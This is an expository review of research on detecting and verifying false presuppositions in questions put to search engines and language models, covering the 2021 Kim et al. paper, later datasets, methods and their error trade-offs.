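# Presupposition Verification for Question Answering: The 2021 Paper by Kim, Pavlick, Karagol Ayan and Ramachandran

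## False assumptions in questions and how common they are

Presupposition verification is the task of checking what a question takes for granted before answering it. "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" takes for granted that some linguist did. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues reported in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021) that Google's search engine answered this question with "Thomas Edison" in January 2021. Edison was not a linguist, and any name would imply that the person named was a linguist who invented the lightbulb. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, answered "When did Marie Curie discover Uranium?" with "1896". Curie did not discover uranium, and any year would imply that she did. Linguists use the word "accommodation" for going along with a presupposition as if it were true.

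The paper appeared at the 2021 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Najoung Kim, of Johns Hopkins University, did the work at Google. Ellie Pavlick was at Brown University and Google Research, and Burcu Karagol Ayan and Deepak Ramachandran were at Google Research. They proposed that a question-answering system state a question's assumptions, check each one against evidence and tell the user which one failed.

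The problem persists in models newer than those of 2021. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they reply, fail to challenge 26–42% of false presuppositions in queries about health, science and general knowledge.

### Presuppositions and their triggers

A presupposition is something a person takes for granted in a sentence or question rather than states. Someone who says "I love my hedgehog" states a feeling and takes for granted that they have a hedgehog. If they don't have one, the presupposition fails and the remark is out of place.

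Many presuppositions come from a particular word or construction, which linguists call a trigger. Kim and colleagues compiled a list of triggers from Stephen Levinson's 1983 textbook *Pragmatics* and a 1992 article by Rob van der Sandt, then kept six types based on how often they occur in search queries. They left out adverbs such as "too" and "also", which are also triggers but are rare in those queries.

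| Trigger | Example | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Question words (who, what, where) | "Who did Jane talk to?" | Jane talked to someone |
| The definite article | "I saw the cat" | There is one particular cat that both speakers have in mind |
| Factive verbs (discover, find out, prove) | "I found out that Emma lied" | Emma did lie |
| Possessive 's | "She likes Fred's sister" | Fred has a sister |
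| Clauses and phrases of time (when, during, while) | "I was walking when the murderer escaped from prison" | There was an escape |
| Counterfactuals (if + past tense) | "I would have been happier if I had a dog" | The speaker has no dog |

Only the first example is a question, so Kim and colleagues rely on a property called projection to apply the other triggers to questions. Projection means that a presupposition often survives changes to the sentence around it. For example, "I like my sister", "I don't like my sister" and "Why do I like my sister?" all presuppose that the speaker has a sister. Kim and colleagues assume that presuppositions survive in all wh-questions, which use words such as who, what, when and how.

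Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this simplifies a difficult area of linguistics. Speakers can cancel a presupposition, as in "Fred's sister didn't call, because Fred has no sister". The status of individual triggers is also disputed. Kim and colleagues follow the philosopher Peter Strawson, who argued in 1950 that "the" in a phrase like "the current monarch of France" presupposes that such a monarch exists and that there is only one. Elizabeth Coppock and David Beaver argued in 2012 that "the" doesn't presuppose existence and presupposes uniqueness only in a weaker sense. Question words are also a doubtful case, since "nobody" is a natural reply to "Who did Jane talk to?" and hardly sounds like a correction.

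### Questions with no answer on the page

To find out how often presuppositions fail in practice, Kim and colleagues used Natural Questions (NQ), a dataset Google released in 2019. It pairs each real, anonymised Google search query with a Wikipedia page. Annotators looked for a paragraph on the page that answered the query and, inside it, a phrase that would do as a short answer. If they found no such paragraph, they marked the question unanswerable. Kim and colleagues report that 51% of NQ questions carry this label.

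An unanswerable question, in this sense, is one for which annotators found no answer in the document supplied with it. The answer may still be easy to find elsewhere. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, cite a query asking when the second season of *This Is Us* came out on DVD. The season's Wikipedia page did not give the date, but another website did. The label also covers queries that need facts from several paragraphs, and strings of keywords that are barely questions. Annotators for some other datasets, such as SQuAD 2.0, wrote unanswerable questions deliberately to confuse the system. The unanswerable questions in NQ arose naturally, so NQ is a better dataset for counting failed presuppositions.

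Systems built for NQ mostly use extraction, which means they copy their answer from the page. Kim and colleagues call this setting "closed-book", but that term now usually means answering with no document at all, so "single-document question answering" is a safer name. Extraction works well when the answer is written down, but badly when the right response is to deny something the question assumes. For example, one query in NQ asks for the stock symbol of Mars candy. Mars has no stock symbol because it is not publicly traded, and a helpful person would say so. But a page about Mars is unlikely to include this, because encyclopedias mostly record what exists, a tendency researchers call reporting bias.

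When a system finds no suitable text to copy, it can return "unanswerable" without explaining why, if its designers allow that. If they don't, it has to give an answer, such as "Thomas Edison".

### The count in Natural Questions

Two of the four authors randomly sampled 100 wh-questions for which all five NQ annotators had found no answer. The questions came from the NQ development set, which researchers use to test systems while building them. For each question, the two judged whether an unverifiable presupposition, one that the Wikipedia page did not support, could explain the lack of an answer. They agreed that it could in 30 cases. Question words triggered the presupposition in 19 of these, "the" in 10 and a factive verb in one. None involved the other three trigger types.

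The two annotators agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.586 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). That value is consistent with one annotator marking 36 questions and the other 44, with 30 marked by both and 20 in dispute. Observed agreement would then be 0.80 and chance agreement about 0.517, which gives (0.80 − 0.517) / (1 − 0.517) = 0.586. The 30% figure is therefore cautious, because it leaves out about 20 questions in which only one of the two experts saw a failed presupposition.

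The paper's main figure is lower, at about 21%, because the sample contained only wh-questions, which make up about 69% of the development set (0.30 × 0.69 = 0.207). This calculation assumes that wh-questions are as common among unanswerable questions as in the whole set. It also counts no false presuppositions among the other queries, though yes/no questions, for example, can have them too ("Did the linguist who invented the lightbulb get rich?").

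A sample of 100 is also small enough for sampling error to matter. A 95% confidence interval around 30% runs from about 22% to 40%, which gives a range of about 15% to 27% for the headline figure. Disagreement between the annotators adds uncertainty that this range doesn't include.

Confusingly, the same analysis produced another 21%. In 21 further questions out of the 100, the authors judged that pointing to a failed presupposition would be partly informative:

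- Nine contained a reference that the system could not resolve, such as "what kind of vw jetta do i have".
- Six came with the wrong page. A question about the Salvation Army's arrival in Australia had a page about the Safe Schools Coalition.
- Three called for a subjective judgement, such as the perfect height for a model.
- Three rested on something too obvious for the page to mention, for instance that the film *How to Make an American Quilt* takes place somewhere.

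These cases are separate from the 30, and the headline figure excludes them. Another eight questions did have an answer on the page, and three were malformed or not questions.

The 21% figure is a share of unanswerable questions, which make up 51% of NQ. Failed presuppositions therefore account for roughly 11% of all NQ questions, or about 8% to 14% allowing for sampling error. Later papers sometimes overlook this distinction. For example, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) cites 21% as the rate for natural questions and sets it beside its own figure, which also covers answerable questions.

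### Unverifiable and false presuppositions

A false presupposition is untrue, while an unverifiable one is not supported by the available source and may be true or false. For example, the Salvation Army did come to Australia, but that is unverifiable from a page about the Safe Schools Coalition. Kim and colleagues counted unverifiable presuppositions, so their 30 cases may include true ones that were missing from the page.

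The closest check comes from Asai and Choi, who examined 450 unanswerable questions from the same development set. They also chose only questions for which no annotator had found an answer, but unlike Kim and colleagues, they then searched the web to find out why each question had gone unanswered. Only 3% had a false premise. One of these was about which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, but none did because the studio had moved the sixth film to 2009. Far more were ill-defined (38%) or were simple factual questions whose answers were not on the supplied page (25%).

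The comparable figure from Kim and colleagues is 21%, seven times as high. Some of the gap may arise because Asai and Choi put each question in only one category, though an ill-defined query can also contain a false assumption. Most of it probably reflects the difference between assumptions that one page doesn't support and assumptions that are false.

Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view of NQ in *CREPE*. They found presuppositions that are false according to general knowledge in fewer than 5% of NQ questions, answerable ones included. If that is right, well over half of the failed presuppositions in the 11% estimate were missing from the page but not false.

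### Why other counts differ

Rates for other kinds of questions are often higher, and they depend on who asks and what researchers count as a false presupposition.

| Count | Questions | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 100 unanswerable wh-questions from NQ | Presuppositions that the page does not support | 30% |
| Asai and Choi | 450 unanswerable questions from NQ | False premises, after a web search | 3% |
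| Yu and colleagues | NQ questions of all kinds | Presuppositions false by general knowledge | Under 5% |
| Yu and colleagues | 3,004 questions from a Reddit forum | False presuppositions that the top-voted reply corrects | 25% |
| Yu and colleagues | 48 unanswerable questions about research papers | False presuppositions, as the researchers judged them | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 questions to ChatGPT | False presuppositions, as the researchers judged them | About 13% |

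The Reddit forum is "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. People often use a search engine to find a date or a name, whereas someone who asks why something happens has usually already formed a theory about it, which may be wrong. Yu and colleagues also suggest that NQ's rate is low because its makers filtered the queries heavily.

Yu and colleagues also define presuppositions more broadly, as whatever the asker expects everyone in the conversation to accept, whether or not a particular word triggers it. One user asked how anything can ever move if every action has an equal and opposite reaction. The user wrongly assumed that both forces act on the same object, but no single word in the question signals that assumption. When Yu and colleagues sorted 50 false presuppositions from the forum by type, only three were false claims that something exists. In Kim and colleagues'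 sample, 29 of the 30 cases came from question words and "the", which mostly trigger presuppositions that something exists.

Even on a single forum, the estimated rate depends heavily on how strictly false assumptions are counted. In 2022, Xu and colleagues put the rate on "Explain Like I'm Five" at 10%. Yu and colleagues attribute their own higher rate to counting partial corrections, which the earlier researchers did not. They used the top-voted reply as a consistent standard, but people who worked without that reply often judged the same questions differently. Of 44 such errors they analysed, 19 were due to ambiguity or to disagreement over whether the question's mistake was important enough to correct.

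Experts also ask questions with false assumptions. The questions about research papers came from specialists in language processing who had missed a detail of the paper or lacked some background. One asked how many annotators took part in a study that used none. The 25% figure for these questions is a share of the unanswerable ones, so it is more comparable to the 21% for NQ than to the rate for the whole Reddit forum.

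The ChatGPT figure comes closest to how people use AI systems today. Wang and colleagues drew messages ending in a question mark from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. One author labelled messages until 100 had a clear label, and two other annotators each gave a second label to half of these. About 13% of the questions contained a false assumption, but this estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 21%, and the annotators disagreed on 15% of the questions, a larger share than they finally counted as having false assumptions. They also discarded messages they could not judge, for example because the subject called for expertise. Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in fields such as medicine and law, where most people asking know little about the subject.

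There is some evidence of false assumptions in medical questions, but no reliable rate. Xiong, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected questions that Google's "People Also Ask" feature shows for the 200 most prescribed drugs in the United States, and found that a "considerable portion" contained incorrect assumptions or dangerous intentions. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) filtered 33,090 exchanges from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. They kept 1,103, or 3.3%, in which the clinician corrected an assumption and answered a substantially different question from the one the patient had asked. In one example, a patient asked whether a resting heart rate of 20, as measured by a smart ring, called for a chest examination, and the clinician replied that the reading could not be right. The 3.3% does not reliably measure how often patients make false assumptions,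 because the filter was designed to find clear cases and excluded exchanges in which the clinician corrected a mistake but still answered the question as asked.

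## Finding the assumptions in a question

A system needs a question's assumptions written as statements before it can check them. Kim and colleagues generated these statements with hand-written rules for their six types of trigger. Later researchers replaced the rules with a language model, partly because many false assumptions have no trigger.

### The rule-based generator

The generator turns a question into a list of statements in four steps:

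1. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, groups the words of the question into a tree of nested phrases. Kim and colleagues used the Berkeley Parser, which dates from 2006.
2. The generator searches the tree for triggers.
3. For each trigger, it takes the relevant phrase from the tree and puts it into one or more fixed templates.
4. It outputs all the resulting statements.

For example, the NQ query "when is the year of the cat in chinese zodiac" contains the trigger "the". The tree shows where the phrase after "the" ends, and the generator puts that phrase into two templates. The outputs are that 'year of the cat in chinese zodiac' exists and that it "is contextually unique", meaning the context picks out a single such year. The existence claim is false because the Chinese zodiac has no cat (the Vietnamese one does). The word "when" is also a trigger, and its template begins "there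 is some point in time that".

Other triggers have their own templates:

| Trigger | Query from NQ, or part of one | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Question word | "which philosopher advocated the idea of return to nature" | "some philosopher advocated the idea of return to nature" |
| Factive verb | "when was it discovered that the sun rotates" | "the sun rotates" |
| Possessive 's | "what do the colors on ecuador's flag mean" | "'ecuador' has 'flag'" |
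| Clause of time | "macbeth when he died in the play" | "he died in the play" |
| Counterfactual | "if the south won the civil war" | "it is not true that the south won the civil war" |

The generator produces two statements from each "how" or "why" question. For "why did jean valjean take care of cosette", they are that he took care of her and that there is some reason he did.

### Errors in the output

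One author checked 162 presuppositions generated from 53 questions, about three per question. Of these, 134 (82.7%) were valid, 18 (11%) were ungrammatical, and 10 (6.2%) were grammatical but not presupposed by the question. If errors were spread at random, about 57% of questions (0.827³) would have an error-free list. The sample included at least 10 presuppositions of each type, so rare triggers were probably more common in it than in ordinary search queries.

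The rules generate some wrong presuppositions because they don't account for what the words mean. The template for 's works for "Elsa's sister", which presupposes that Elsa has a sister, but it also turns "Bachelor's degree" into "'Bachelor' has 'degree'".

The generator also makes an error on the query "who does pip believe is estella's mother", about two characters in *Great Expectations*. It outputs "'estella' has 'mother'", but the possessive is part of what Pip believes, which may be untrue, so the asker need not share the assumption. Presuppositions do not always project from a phrase after "believe", but the generator treats such a phrase like any other.

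Such errors could lead a system to reject a sound question because it found no evidence that "Bachelor" has "degree". Kim and colleagues therefore corrected the presuppositions by hand before testing methods for checking them. Their 82.7% figure covers only the statements the generator produced, and they did not measure how many presuppositions it missed.

### False assumptions without a trigger

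The rules miss some presuppositions because they have no template for the trigger. "What vitamins should I stop taking after becoming pregnant?" presupposes that the asker was taking vitamins, but "stop" is not among the six types. More templates could fix this, but they would not help with "Are multiple ultrasounds dangerous for my baby?" The asker assumes that the effects of ultrasound add up, and no particular word signals that assumption. Both examples come from *Pregnant Questions* (Srikanth, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023), which criticises the rule-based generator for overlooking assumptions that depend on knowledge of the subject.

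The breakdown by Yu and colleagues of 50 false presuppositions from CREPE, their dataset of Reddit questions, gives an idea of how common such cases are:

| Type | Share | Example of a false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| False predicate | 30% | Power plants store current |
| False property | 22% | The cement blocks that martial artists break are strong |
| False causal or other link between facts | 22% | People cannot reproduce Roman concrete because they lack the technology (the recipe was lost) |
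| False clause | 14% | Water has to be at 100 degrees to become steam |
| False claim of existence | 6% | A one-terabyte hard disk has 70 gigabytes of unusable space |
| Overlooked exceptions | 4% | All insects have short lives |
| Annotation error | 2% | None |

The rules would catch some of these false assumptions, even though few are claims of existence. For example, the template for "how" would turn "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" into the false claim that current is stored there. False properties and false links are harder for the rules to catch. When someone asks how martial artists avoid breaking their hands on cement blocks, the same template produces only the true claim that they avoid it. It misses the mistake about the blocks because that mistake is not in the question's wording. False properties and false links make up 44% of the sample, with a 95% confidence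 interval of about 31% to 58%.

It can also be unclear whether the asker made the assumption. One user asked how executives can sit on the boards of several large companies. The user may have assumed that boards handle day-to-day business, or may just be curious. Yu and colleagues consider such cases inherently debatable.

Kim and colleagues also trained T5, an earlier Google language model, to write out the false presupposition in questions that contained one. People rated the results about 1.8 to 2.0 out of 3, compared with 2.8 for presuppositions written by annotators. The models usually wrote something the asker had taken for granted, but about half the time that assumption was true. Finding the false assumption therefore requires knowledge of the subject as well as of language.

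### True statements, false expectations

Wang and Blanco (2025), in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, argue that a question can rest on a false assumption even if everything it states is true. Their example is "Why can bald people grow beards?" Bald people can grow beards, but the question suggests that the asker thinks facial hair is the same as the hair on the head. Similarly, people who ask how we can see the moon in the middle of the day know that it is visible then, but mistakenly assume it should be visible only at night.

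Wang and Blanco conclude that finding false assumptions cannot be treated as fact verification, the task of deciding whether a source supports a claim. To test this, they had GPT-4 rewrite each question as a statement. MiniCheck, a fact-verification model from 2024, then judged whether evidence supported the statement. On CREPE, this method did much worse than asking GPT-4o whether the question contained a false assumption, even when people had selected the evidence for MiniCheck.

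The results for search queries are less clear. On (QA)², a set of Google queries that Najoung Kim and other colleagues published in 2023, MiniCheck did slightly better than GPT-4o without evidence (73.3% against 72.3%). This may be because false assumptions in search queries are more often stated outright. For example, "When did the San Andreas Fault last erupt?" assumes that the fault has erupted before, which a fact-checker can reject as false.

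The argument also applies more to finding assumptions than to checking them, because once someone has written down an assumption such as "head hair is the same as facial hair", checking it is ordinary fact verification.

### Listing assumptions with a language model

Wang and Blanco's own method replaces the rules with a prompt. It asks GPT-4o to list the explicit and implicit assumptions in a question, each as a full sentence, and to consider what the asker intends. The prompt includes four worked examples. For the question about beards, the list is:

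- There are people who are bald.
- Bald people can have beards.
- Head hair is the same as facial hair.

A language model then checks each of these "atomic assumptions" separately, with or without sentences from Wikipedia as evidence. If any assumption fails, the system marks the whole question as having a false assumption. Here the third one fails, which also shows the user what is wrong. GPT-4o produced 4.7 assumptions per question on average.

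Wang and Blanco tested the method on (QA)², CREPE and FalseQA. FalseQA, which Shengding Hu and colleagues introduced in *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023), contains 2,365 pairs of questions that annotators wrote for the dataset. Each pair has one false-premise question and one sound question. The table gives accuracy for (QA)² and FalseQA. For CREPE, where sound questions outnumber false-premise questions three to one, it gives F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

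| Method | (QA)² | CREPE | FalseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, with retrieved evidence | 73.3 | 52.6 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4o asked directly | 72.3 | 62.6 | 73.8 |
| o1 asked directly | 75.1 | 67.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o asked directly, with retrieved evidence | 76.5 | 69.2 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4o with a list of assumptions | 71.4 | 69.5 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o with a list and retrieved evidence | 73.9 | 69.9 | 86.0 |

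Without evidence, listing a question's assumptions raised GPT-4o's score by about 7 points on CREPE and 9 on FalseQA. With evidence, the gains shrank to 0.7 and 2.1 points, and on (QA)² the list lowered the score by 2.6 points. For GPT-4o, then, the list is mainly useful for showing which assumption failed.

Meta's Llama 3 70B, a weaker model, gained more. With evidence, it improved by almost 8 points on both CREPE and FalseQA when it checked GPT-4o's lists. Some of that gain could come from GPT-4o's knowledge, since a good list points to the likely mistake. When Llama wrote its own lists, it still gained 6.6 points on CREPE but only 1.4 on FalseQA.

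These models date from 2024. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, led GPT-4o by 3 to 7 points without evidence, and researchers have found similar gaps since. In May 2026, Sathyanathan and colleagues reported that reasoning models were 2–11% more accurate than other models on queries with presuppositions.

Because one failed assumption is enough to mark a question as flawed, false alarms become more likely as the list of assumptions gets longer. If a model wrongly rejected 5% of true assumptions, independently of one another, then with 4.7 assumptions per question it would wrongly mark about 21% of the questions whose assumptions are all true (1 − 0.95^4.7).

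In August 2026, Wang and colleagues, a separate group, tested a version of the method on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, using questions about cancer. Without retrieved evidence, the share of questions with false assumptions whose answers got the top score for correction rose from 29% to 84%. But the share of questions without false assumptions that got a fully normal answer fell from 100% to 53%. The researchers blame this drop on the checking step, which rejected many true assumptions.

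### Assumptions missing from the list

Wang and Blanco checked the lists for 200 questions from each dataset by hand. Precision, the share of listed assumptions that were valid, was 95–98% for GPT-4o, 87–90% for Llama 3 70B and 75–83% for the much smaller Mistral 7B. They could not measure recall, the share of a question's assumptions that the list included, because nobody knows what a complete list would contain. For instance, a question about ice cubes assumes that water can freeze in the shape of a cube, but it is unclear whether that is worth listing.

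A list of assumptions can have high precision and still omit the false one. If the list for the beard question contained only the first two assumptions, its precision would be perfect, and the system would pass the question as sound. Something like this seems to have happened with another of Wang and Blanco's examples, "Why are ice cubes mostly clear but icebergs are white?" They present it as a question with a false assumption, yet all four assumptions on its list passed the check. According to the retrieved evidence, icebergs look white because they have snow on them. The asker may have assumed that the white surface was bare ice, but this assumption was not on the list.

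In another experiment, Wang and Blanco took 100 questions per dataset that GPT-4o had correctly marked as containing a false assumption. They told the model that each question contained one and asked it to explain what it was. Its explanations were correct for 86% of the (QA)² questions and 93% of the FalseQA questions, but only 67% of the CREPE questions. The error rates are only an indirect measure of how often the model failed to find the assumption, because an explanation also counted as wrong if it added a false claim.

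Srikanth and colleagues measured recall more directly, using as their standard health professionals' lists of what people asking about pregnancy and infant care probably believed. The lists included implicatures, which a question suggests without taking for granted. For example, "Which immunity injections can I skip for my baby?" presupposes that skipping some is fine, while asking whether it is enough for a baby to have most of them only suggests it.

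The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 seven worked examples and had it write its own lists for 152 questions. It missed 63% of the 200 expert-written beliefs in the sample (53% of the presuppositions and 71% of the implicatures). Implicatures were also more likely than presuppositions to be false or subjective. Current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5, so these rates are probably out of date. The experts' lists may also have been incomplete, and some of the beliefs GPT-3.5 missed were true and needed no correction.

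## Checking the assumptions against evidence

After a system lists a question's assumptions, its verifier decides which of them the evidence supports. In 2021, the best verifier that Kim and colleagues tested was barely more accurate than giving every assumption the same label. Recent language models reject almost all false assumptions, but they also reject many true ones.

### The verification dataset

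Kim and colleagues tested the verifiers on their hand-corrected presuppositions, leaving out any that the question did not actually presuppose. Two of the authors labelled 462 presuppositions as verifiable or not verifiable, using only the Wikipedia page supplied with each question. A presupposition counted as verifiable if any statement on the page asserted or implied it. The annotators agreed fairly well (kappa 0.658) and settled their disagreements by discussion.

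Kim et al. used 234 presuppositions for development and 228 for testing. The split is slightly uneven because all the presuppositions from one question had to stay in the same set.

### Four kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text implies another. Wikipedia pages are often too long for an NLI model, so the verifier splits the page into sentences and compares the presupposition with each one. It labels the presupposition verifiable if at least one sentence implies it. Kim and colleagues tried two versions of ALBERT, a language model from 2020. One was trained on MNLI, a general dataset of sentence pairs, and the other on QNLI, whose sentences come from Wikipedia.

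Kim and colleagues then trained the QNLI version further, because general NLI data do not focus on the kinds of statements their templates produce, such as claims that something "is contextually unique". They paired presuppositions from 1,000 NQ questions with sentences from the matching pages, and three raters judged whether each sentence supported the presupposition. This produced 15,929 labelled pairs.

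Another verifier, KGAT, was trained on FEVER, a 2018 dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. KGAT can use evidence from several sentences together, which should help when no single sentence shows whether an assumption is true. For example, a page rarely states explicitly that there is only one of something, so a verifier may need to check the whole page.

The last verifier combines rules with NLI. It runs the presupposition generator on the Wikipedia page as well as on the question. A sentence that mentions Ecuador's flag, for instance, would produce the presupposition that Ecuador has a flag. An NLI model then compares the page's presuppositions with the question's. Simple text matching would not work because Wikipedia tends to use more descriptive phrases than search queries do.

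### Scores on the test set

| Verifier | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the more common label | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| NLI model trained on MNLI | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FEVER model (KGAT) | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| NLI model trained on QNLI | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| QNLI model with further training | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Hybrid, using the page's sentences and presuppositions | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Hybrid with further training | 0.79 | 0.60 |

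Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Always predicting the more common label gives an F1 of about 0.88 on that label and 0 on the other, for a macro F1 of 0.44.

The best verifier beat this baseline by one point of accuracy, or about two of the 228 items. That is well within sampling error, since a 95% confidence interval around 79% runs from about 73% to 84%. Macro F1 rose much more, by 16 points, because the verifier recognised some items with the rarer label. Its scores are consistent with correctly labelling about 12 of the roughly 50 such items and wrongly giving that label to about 10 others. This would raise the F1 for the rarer label from 0 to about 0.33, but the 10 new mistakes would cancel most of the gain in accuracy.

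On these figures, the best verifier misclassified about three-quarters of the examples with the rarer label. Kim and colleagues don't say which label was rarer, so we can't tell whether the verifier accepted most of the presuppositions that the page didn't support or rejected most of those that it did.

### Sources of error

Because the rule requires only one supporting sentence, false support becomes more likely on longer pages. Suppose a page has 200 sentences, none of which supports the presupposition, and the NLI model has a 1% chance of wrongly classifying each sentence as support, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Requiring two supporting sentences would lower the chance of false support to about 60%, but the verifier would then reject presuppositions that the page states only once. Kim and colleagues note that one sentence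 would be enough for a perfect verifier and that developers could adjust the number, but they used one throughout.

KGAT's ability to combine sentences did not help in practice, as it scored slightly below the QNLI model on both measures.

The verifiers also received each presupposition without its question. One NQ query is "what is loihi and where does it originate from", about an underwater volcano near Hawaii. The generator produced the presupposition "there is some place that it originates from". The page supports this, but the verifier labelled it unverifiable, perhaps because the input didn't show what "it" meant.

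### Early tests of language models

Later researchers asked language models to judge whether an assumption is true, which a model can do using either what it learned in training or a supplied page. *Syn-QA2* (Daswani, Sawant and Kim, 2024) tested this with 1,812 pairs of questions. The two questions in a pair differ in a single name or title, and only one has a false assumption. For example, one question asks how the actors Imran Khan and Aamir Khan are related, and the other replaces Imran Khan with Ranbir Kapoor, who is not related to Aamir Khan.

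Of these pairs, 1,165 came from Wikidata, a database of facts, and the other 647 from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts. The researchers generated 1,953 candidate pairs from Wikidata but discarded 788 after checking by hand, because changing the name had not made the assumption false.

The models had to say whether each question contained a false assumption. GPT-3.5 did best on the Wikidata questions, with 62% accuracy, and GPT-4 did best on the HotpotQA questions, with 67%. Giving the same answer every time would score 50%. Llama 2 70B and Flan-T5, a Google model, had similar accuracy but opposite biases. Llama 2 70B answered that most questions had a false assumption, whatever they asked, and scored 50% on both sets. Flan-T5 leaned heavily towards "no" and scored 49% and 48%.

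GPT-4 did better with search results, reaching 77% and 76%, but Daswani and colleagues tested this on only 120 pairs from each set, at a total cost of about $100.

GPT-4 often did better at answering a question than at detecting whether it contained a false assumption. It gave acceptable answers to 89% of a sample of Wikidata questions, but detected false assumptions in that set with only 60% accuracy. Daswani and colleagues suggest that questions about other questions may be unusually hard for language models to process. These models are several generations old, but newer ones share Llama 2's tendency to reject too much.

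### The trade-off between two kinds of error

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published the broadest comparison of methods so far on both kinds of questions. They used four benchmarks: (QA)², CREPE, the Wikidata part of Syn-QA2, and Cancer-Myth.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the last of these, *Cancer-Myth*, from 994 common myths about cancer. Language models wrote patients' questions based on the myths, and the researchers kept questions where a model failed to correct the mistake. Physicians then approved 585 of them. Ordinary models therefore score low partly because the researchers chose questions that a model had already failed. A later version added 150 questions that physicians confirmed had no false assumptions.

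Wang and colleagues compared seven approaches:

| Approach | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | The model answers, with no instruction about false assumptions |
| Self-critique | The prompt tells the model to look for errors in the question first |
| Identification | The model decides whether the question has a false assumption, then responds accordingly |
| Prompt tuning | A program called GEPA repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best |
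| Listing and checking | The model lists the assumptions and checks each one before it answers (three variants) |
| Disabling attention heads | Researchers switch off parts of the model linked to false-premise errors |
| Fine-tuning | The model trains further on questions with and without false assumptions |

They ran most of these on Gemini 3 Flash and on four small open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. For methods that used evidence, they provided no passages, the four most relevant passages or all the passages. Gemini 3 Flash could also search the web.

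Gemini 3 Flash then scored each response from 1 to 5. For a question with a false assumption, a 5 meant the response clearly identified and corrected the assumption. For an ordinary question, a 5 meant the response answered without challenging the question. The correctness of the answer did not affect scores for ordinary questions, so those scores measure unnecessary challenges rather than accuracy.

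In almost every setting, methods that did better on questions with false assumptions did worse on ordinary ones. Direct answering was best on ordinary questions but rarely corrected a false assumption.

Fine-tuning gave the most extreme result. On Cancer-Myth, without supplied evidence, it raised the share of false assumptions that Qwen2.5 7B fully corrected from 1% to 62%, but the model then challenged every ordinary question. This may be because the false-assumption questions in the training data were about cancer while the ordinary ones came from a different dataset, so the model could have learned to challenge any question about cancer. On CREPE, where both kinds of question came from the same forum, fine-tuning caused few unnecessary challenges, but the model also corrected fewer false assumptions than before.

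### What the trade-off costs

To estimate the overall effect, Wang and colleagues weighted the two scores by how often each kind of question occurs. They used their estimate that 13% of questions to ChatGPT contain a false assumption:

Weighted score = 0.13 × score on false-assumption questions + 0.87 × score on ordinary questions

They conclude that direct answering is the best method by this measure. The table shows the calculation for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth without supplied evidence, using averages worked out from their published results.

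| Method | False-assumption questions | Ordinary questions | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Prompt tuned on false-assumption questions | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |

Tuning the prompt only on questions with false assumptions nearly solves that problem. Compared with direct answering, it gains 2.71 points on these questions, which make up 13% of the total, but loses 2.44 points on the other 87%. It would beat direct answering only if at least about 47% of questions had false assumptions. Tuning on both kinds of question improves correction less, but with little loss on the rest, and the weighted score is about the same as for direct answering.

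The weighted score also treats the two errors as equally serious, which is debatable in medicine. In one Cancer-Myth question, a woman's companions have told her that she will get no treatment because her lymphoma is advanced, and her child asks what to expect. Advanced lymphoma is sometimes curable, so accepting the assumption could do far more harm than challenging an assumption unnecessarily. At the 13% rate, the prompt tuned on false-assumption questions would match direct answering only if a point lost on a false-assumption question mattered about six times as much as a point lost on an ordinary one.

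### Why checkers reject true assumptions

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues tested the checking step alone. They gave the models assumptions that were already written out, so no error could come from the listing step. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Benchmark | Evidence | False assumptions judged correctly | True assumptions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | None | 93% | 33% |
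| Cancer-Myth | Web search | 96% | 31% |
| Cancer-Myth | Web search, with reasoning | 98% | 21% |
| Syn-QA2 | None | 92% | 74% |
| Syn-QA2 | Web search | 94% | 76% |
| Syn-QA2 | Web search, with reasoning | 94% | 76% |

The smaller models were usually worse. With all the available evidence, Qwen2.5 7B rejected all 100 false assumptions from Cancer-Myth but also 108 of the 116 true ones, which is only slightly better than rejecting everything.

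High accuracy on false assumptions is of limited use if most assumptions are true. Suppose each question had one assumption to check and 13% of those assumptions were false. If Gemini 3 Flash with web search made errors at the same rates as on Cancer-Myth, only about 17% of its rejections would be correct. At its Syn-QA2 error rates, about 37% would be correct.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to models rejecting assumptions they cannot prove. Giving models more evidence did not reliably fix this. On Syn-QA2, four relevant passages raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on true assumptions from 23% to 44%, but supplying all the passages lowered it to 13%. Gemini 3 Flash did worse with passages than without them.

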